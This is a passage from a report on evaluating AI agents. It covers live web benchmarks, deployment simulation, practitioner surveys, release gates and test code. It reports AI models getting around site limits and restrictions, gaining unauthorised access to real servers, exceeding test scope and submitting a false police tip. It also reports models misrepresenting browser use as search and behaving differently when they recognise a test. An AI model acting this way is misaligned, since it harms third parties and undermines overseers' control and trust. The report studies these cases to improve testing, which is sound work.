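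Changes to websites can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. If redesigns made 15 of 300 tasks impossible over a year, an agent that used to solve 40% of the tasks would lose about 2 percentage points. On live sites, a stored baseline is therefore less useful than running the old and new versions over the same days, when both encounter roughly the same pages.

In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 40.0% of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks in one harness and 36.7% in another. This ten-task gap could come from the harness, chance or changes to the 136 websites between the two runs.

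Repeated trials also have real effects. If a team ran 20 trials to estimate how reliably an agent books tables, it would make 20 real bookings unless it blocked the last request in each trial. The team also usually can't query the restaurant's database to check a booking, so graders have to rely on what the agent saw and did. For example, the automatic grader in *An Illusion of Progress?* picks out the important screenshots because a whole run contains too many for the judge to process.

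### The October 2026 report

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on things Claude had done on real websites and servers without anyone intending it. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
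- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

Most of them are examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A grader that checks only the outcome can reward this. For example, if the task is to find a figure in a paid report, such a grader passes an agent that gets the figure without paying and fails one that stops and explains the problem.

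On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the form as someone who might have information about a case, which upset the Philadelphia police. Persistence does not seem to explain the incident, since nothing in Fortune's account suggests that Claude had to work around a restriction. Sending a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form, and the harness did not stop it.

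Anthropic did not discover the false tip until 28 September, 72 days later, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). It then took more than a week to tell the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that they learned of the tip on 7 October, while Landymore gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

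The website had automatically marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the impact was small. Evaluators who send made-up tasks to random pages can't count on every site having a spam filter.

### More serious incidents earlier in the year

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than several that came to light between July and September. The table compares those with the false tip.

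| Evaluation | Why the agent was online | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner | By mistake | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | On purpose | The model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations |
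| Made-up tasks on random web pages | On purpose | Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip |

In the first row, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also shows how hard it was to find such cases afterwards. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in it from January.

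Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar severity.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. The test also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

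Nine of 43 runs is 21%. Even at that rate, a team that ran five trials would have a 31% chance of seeing no such behaviour. A few uneventful trials are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to leave online.

### The suspension and its alternatives

Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026; Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026). According to Europa Press, the suspension will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic is also changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

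The suspension prevents Anthropic from running live benchmarks like Online-Mind2Web internally and leaves it with fewer ways to check whether the new training works on real sites. It applies only to evaluations, although some of the reported actions happened when employees were using Claude for other purposes.

Programmatic tests could prevent some of these incidents, because both the connection to the internet and the tools that submit forms are ordinary code. Here is a sketch of two such tests:

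```python
def test_container_is_offline():
    assert not container.can_reach("probe.our-team.example")

def test_harness_blocks_forms():
    site = FakeWebsite()
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("submit_form", '{"page": "/tips", "text": "I saw it."}'),
        text("Done."),
    ])
    run_agent(model, web_tools(site, read_only=True), ["Try out this page."])
    assert site.forms_received == []
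```

The first test tries to reach a server the team runs for this purpose, and fails if the container can connect. A harness could repeat it before every trial, since one wrong setting can put an agent online. The second test has a scripted model submit a tip, then checks that the form never arrives. Neither test requires predicting what the real model will do.

Blocking all forms is stricter than ClawBench's approach, but it suits a test in which the model makes up its own tasks, because nobody can say beforehand which requests would do harm. It also makes the test less realistic, since many sites use forms for searches and logins. It would not have prevented everything in the October report, because an agent can reach restricted data just by reading pages. Cutting off internet access prevents both harmful form submissions and access to restricted pages, but it removes the live web from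 the test.

A harness that stays online can keep a separate list of every form it submits, which a person could check each day. A person checking it on 19 July would have had a good chance of noticing a message to a murder tip line.

### Models that recognise a test

Moving an agent into a simulation can make test results misleading, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it does with users.

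*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used three measures of how often this might be a problem for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. First, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Second, a monitor looked for reasoning in which the model explicitly recognised a test of its alignment. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or check the model's work.

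| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning recognises an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, OpenAI's private coding benchmark | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

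The first column shows that the tests are easy to recognise when someone asks. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. Some real conversations looked like tests too, usually because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

That does not mean GPT-5.2 noticed every test while it was working. The other two columns are better evidence of how often it did, and their figures are much lower. Williams and colleagues also found that this kind of reasoning was more often judged to have affected the model's decisions in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. They did not measure how much the test scores would change if the model had not noticed it was being tested.

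A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat a real system as simulated. In the incidents with the outside partner's tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation, but the systems it entered were real. If a model takes risks because it believes nothing around it is real, a wrong setting in the harness becomes much more dangerous.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers have tried a method between artificial tests and live access, which they call deployment simulation. It works like this:

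1. A program picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps everything up to and including each message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. LLM judges with fixed instructions count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast for the new model.
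5. After the release, the same judges assess real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecast.

In deployment simulation, OpenAI tests a new model by replaying users' old messages to it. VS Code's developers instead replay a model's old replies, recorded in the repository, to test new code. Deployment simulation is a live evaluation because the new model generates new replies, although no user sees them.

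Because the messages come from real users, little suggests a test. The judge classed 5.1% of the simulated transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, and metagaming occurred in 0.08%.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although the forecasts included a software improvement made after the release. They compared the results with those of two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed no change from the previous model.

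When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. It also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for six of nine kinds of prohibited content.

A forecast that assumed no change was much harder to beat. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what chance would give, and was not more accurate overall. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was closer for 8. But a team can't know before the release which rates will change that much, so it can't limit its use of the simulation to those cases.

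Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. Some of that correlation is probably because common problems tend to stay common and rare ones rare, so a forecast of no change would also correlate with the actual rates.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulation software and the software that serves users. When the researchers removed the effect of such differences from their calculations, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected the software.

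The method had more success with calculator hacking in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. The automatic audit would have found it before the release. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other misbehaviours, because the researchers ran it in retrospect and calculator hacking is the only new misbehaviour they know of from that period.

Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Even more common faults require a large sample. In an example from OpenAI's alignment blog, it takes 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of observing a fault with a true rate of 0.003% at least once. The refund agent's shop may not have that many customers in a year.

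### Privacy and missing tools

Real conversations contain private information, so OpenAI analysed only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models. It automatically removed account details and other identifying information before the study, and published only overall rates.

These protections also make the sample less representative. It left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and traffic from other companies' applications. Conversations with attached files were also missing, for technical reasons. A forecast from this sample could therefore be wrong about a business customer who uploads contracts. Automatic filters may also miss cases where the story itself could identify a person, such as an unusual illness in a small town.

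Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough comparison but a poor basis for deciding whether a particular fault is rare enough to accept.

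Tools are the hardest part to replay. Suppose an old conversation with the refund agent includes a lookup of order A173. As with VS Code's recordings, the stored result can't be reused if the new model requests something else, such as all the customer's orders. Letting an unreleased model query and change the live database would bring back the danger the simulation was supposed to avoid.

The researchers used a second language model to make up the missing results. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. To make the results realistic, they gave the second model four aids:

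- the original session, so that it could repeat or adapt earlier results
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a container where it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, so its accuracy with all four was no better than chance.

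That result depends on the judge, and a stronger one might still find differences. The judge and the model that simulated the tools were both GPT-5.4, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both over eight rounds. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, which a team can't expect when its agent works with a payment service or an airline's booking system. A simulated tool response can also look real but be wrong. If the simulator reports that a refund succeeded when the real service would have rejected it, the new model's next steps are weak evidence of what it would do in the shop.

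## How teams with deployed agents combine the methods

Replaying past conversations to test a new model, as OpenAI does, takes far more traffic than many agents have. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that 43% of the deployed agents in its survey serve only hundreds of users. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot.

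### Human review without benchmarks

Only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. According to the paper's abstract, the 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so some of them may have relied mainly on another. With 31 answers, the margin of error for the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%.

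Much of this checking happens while the agent is working. At one company, for example, an agent suggests fixes for faults in a live system, and an engineer decides whether to apply them. This step can stop a bad action, but it doesn't show whether a new version of the agent is worse than the old one unless the team records how often people reject the agent's suggestions.

Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected results). They relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One had experts label the tasks from scratch, and four used existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

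The teams gave several reasons for doing without benchmarks. In regulated fields such as health insurance there is little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company whose voice agent has different tools and dialogue for each client found that no single benchmark would fit them all. Results can also be slow to arrive. For example, an LLM agent's mistake in insurance work may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. Teams with coding agents could check their agents' work more easily because they could compile the code and run its tests.

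Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. In two of the cases, the judge gives each answer a confidence score, and experts check the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The sample matters because the judge can be wrong even when its score is high. Suppose 900 answers get high scores and experts check 45 of them. If they find two errors, the best estimate is that 40 of the 900 are wrong, though the true number could be from about 5 to 135.

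Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional network. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. They advertised the survey at Berkeley events, in an online course and on social media. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of what the whole industry does.

### What later surveys add

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025. It found that 52% of organisations ran evaluations on test sets and 37% evaluated real traffic. Among respondents with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells evaluation software, so its audience may test more than most. Even in this group, many teams keep transcripts that they never grade, since 89% had some way of recording what their agents do.

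*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents survey answers from 1,048 people. Evaluation was the problem they named most often, and their most common evaluation method was still informal review, in which someone tries the system and judges whether the answers seem good. Among respondents who build with agents, the share whose agents can change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year, although the two surveys had different samples. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had kept their agents read-only to limit the damage from mistakes. If fewer teams now do so, a fault that testing misses can do more harm. Most agents still need a person in the loop, according to Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026), the written account of the survey Yaron presents.

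Builders of coding agents seem to test more systematically. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 of them between February and May 2026 and surveyed another 80. Their teams used tests to check predictable code and evaluations to measure what the agent could do. One interviewee's team had built benchmarks for "almost every feature". One reason may be that code is easier to check than insurance decisions. Another may be that 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, which can afford more testing.

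Even with benchmarks, 18 of the 20 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's work was good. One said they had run the same model and harness twice, got different scores, and could not tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the harness.

### One team's release gate

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant still in internal use. Whenever a developer merges a change into the main branch, the real system answers a bank of test questions, including ordinary requests, research over several messages, questions about features that don't exist, and prompt injections. The gate then calculates five measures.

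| Measure | Required for release | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations that keep earlier context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers needing a source that cite one | At least 80% | 50–100% |

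If every measure meets its threshold, the gate promotes the build. If any measure falls below 70% of its threshold (56% for citations), the gate rejects the build and calls for a rollback. Otherwise, the gate holds the build until engineers have looked at it.

Over four weeks, the gate promoted 36 builds and put none on hold. It rejected only the first two builds, which cited a source in just half of the answers that needed one. By the third run, the figure was 100%.

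Maiorano calculates that without the citation measure, the gate would have promoted both bad builds. This is true by definition, because the citation measure classed them as severe failures. No other measure ever blocked a build. The safety score was 97% in all nine runs with 86 questions and 96% in all eight with 106, so it never distinguished one version of the assistant from another. The threshold for task success is also loose. Before the study, the assistant normally completed 92% to 95% of its tasks, but the gate would promote a build that completed only 80%.

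The published pseudocode has a fault of its own, because it treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time. Followed literally, it would reject a build that answers in 9 seconds and accept one that takes 20. The gate the team used must work differently, since it promoted fast builds. Two lines of programmatic testing would expose the mistake:

```python
good = {"success": 98, "context": 100, "seconds": 9,
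        "safety": 97, "citations": 100}
assert decide(good) == "PROMOTE"
assert decide({**good, "seconds": 20}) != "PROMOTE"
```

Maiorano also had two people and an LLM judge review 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The table shows how many they rejected. The human counts are calculated from the paper's agreement figures.

| Reviewer | Rejected among 20 answers that failed the automatic checks | Rejected among 40 that passed |
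|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
| Second person | 2 | 4 |
| LLM judge | 7 | 9 |

The second person rejected 10% of both groups, so that person's verdicts had no relation to the automatic ones (a kappa of 0). Part of the explanation is that 16 of the 20 failures were for slow answers, and a reviewer who reads only the text can't see how long an answer took.

The rejected answers among the 40 passes are more worrying. The nine that the judge rejected included truncated answers, made-up product features and generic replies to specific questions. If people would reject 10% to 15% of all passing answers, as they did here, the assistant's real success rate would be closer to 85% to 90% than to the gate's average of 98%. That estimate depends on 40 answers and two reviewers who often disagreed about which were bad (kappa 0.36).

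### Different methods at different stages

Anthropic recommends combining methods because each one misses faults that another can catch.

| Stage | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Automated evaluations of each change to the agent or model | Find faults before users do |
| After release | Monitoring | Find unexpected failures and changes in how people use the agent |
| After release, with enough traffic | A/B tests of important changes | Measure the effect on users |
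| Throughout | User reports and a weekly sample of transcripts | Find problems that no test covers |
| Occasionally | Structured grading by people | Calibrate LLM judges and assess subjective qualities |

Cost is the main objection to running live evaluations on every change. One engineer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said this would make testing "prohibitively" expensive. The teams in that study instead tested on representative subsets, used smaller models and ran tests in stages, and about 75% of survey respondents rated such measures effective. Programmatic tests are a natural first stage.

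Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures works because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80% takes about 36 trials per version by the sample-size formula used for the Claude Code regressions, compared with thousands for a 3-point fall. Good tasks can come from the bug tracker, the support queue and whatever developers already check by hand before a release, and a team can begin with the failures that affect the most users.

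Anthropic suggests moving a task to a regression suite once the agent passes it reliably, because by then the task no longer shows developers what to improve. As with Gemini CLI's tests, a few passes in a row are not enough to justify moving a task. The video-editing company Descript runs separate suites for quality and regressions.

Human graders need calibrating too. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. A stricter reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each batch. This reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague's on the same batches, enough to lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent stayed the same. The raw scores therefore levelled off, but the scores corrected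 for this difference rose by 0.53 standard deviations.

The correction was possible because the two reviewers had worked on the same batches. It assumes that neither reviewer received harder interviews and that their standards stayed constant. Support tickets give some independent evidence of improvement, since tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical problems.

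The agent's scores also moved between its recorded releases, perhaps because the model changed or the agent interviewed different people. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, a score is too uncertain to be much use. The estimate is imprecise because most of the movement came from a few sudden changes, but it is a reason to repeat evaluations even when nobody has changed the agent's code.

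### An illustrative test plan

Suppose the refund agent's developers run their programmatic tests on every change, which takes seconds. Before each release, they also run 50 live tasks with five trials each, or 250 trials. At $1.84 and 73 seconds a trial, this costs

250 × $1.84 = $460

and takes about five hours in sequence, or about 15 minutes with 20 trials running at once. The two figures come from different agents. The cost is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average, and the time is the median conversation with Lumivate's food-ordering agent. The real run would probably take longer, because some conversations last much longer than the median and the team has to wait for the slowest.

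The live evaluations cost about $24,000 a year when run on one release a week, and would cost about $1.2 million a year if run on ten changes every working day.

The plan can detect only large drops in the overall score. If the old version passed 90% of its 250 trials, the new one's true success rate would have to fall to about 81% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The team can also look at each task separately and investigate any that fails at least twice in five trials. If every task normally succeeds 98% of the time, this rule raises a false alarm in about 17% of releases. It has about an 81% chance of catching a task whose success rate has fallen to 50%, but only a 26% chance if the rate has fallen to 80%. Another 20 trials of a suspicious task cost about $37 and show more clearly whether its success rate has dropped.

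After the release, the developers monitor refunds, errors and costs, and read a sample of transcripts every week. With only a few hundred customers, an A/B test would be too small to detect most changes.

### From a complaint to a test

Suppose a customer writes that two weeks ago the refund agent promised $80 for a broken kettle, but the money never came. The transcript shows that the agent looked up the order, read the policy and requested the right refund. The refund tool returned "refund sent", and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. But the payment service's log shows that the service declined the refund because the customer's card had expired.

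The developers first turn the complaint into a live task. They create a test order with an expired card and a simulated customer who asks for a refund. A trial passes if the agent tells the customer that the payment failed and hands the case to a colleague. The agent fails all ten trials.

The failures alone don't show what to fix. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products with language models and found that teams often collect results but can't turn them into improvements. They can't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval step or the model. For the refund agent, comparing the transcript with the payment log shows that the tool treated every reply from the payment service as a success, so the model received false information.

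Because the cause is in code, the developers can reproduce it with a scripted model:

```python
def test_declined_refund_reaches_model():
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("refund", '{"order": "A173", "amount": 80}'),
        text("A colleague will contact you."),
    ])
    shop = FakeShop(payment_reply="declined: card expired")
    run_agent(model, shop.tools, ["My kettle arrived broken."])

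    assert shop.refunds == []
    assert "declined" in str(model.requests[1][-1])
```

The second assertion fails on the old code because the harness sends the model "refund sent". It passes once the developers correct the tool, and the test then runs on every change.

They also rerun the live task to see how the real model responds to the new message. Suppose the agent now passes eight of ten trials, but in the other two it reads "declined" and still promises the money. This second fault is in the model's behaviour. To study it without running the whole task live, the developers can script the conversation up to the declined payment and let the real model continue, as Kohl and colleagues do with their driver assistant.

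A clearer instruction in the prompt might help, but even if the agent passed 20 out of 20 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. It is safer to have code write the refund confirmation from the payment record and to tell the model to leave it to the harness. Programmatic tests can then check the confirmation, while the live task stays in the suite to check whether the model still adds promises of its own.

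If the agent had instead paid a refund 45 days after delivery because the 30-day limit was only in the prompt, the developers could move the limit into the refund tool. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk rules this way, and 81% of their survey respondents rated the practice effective.
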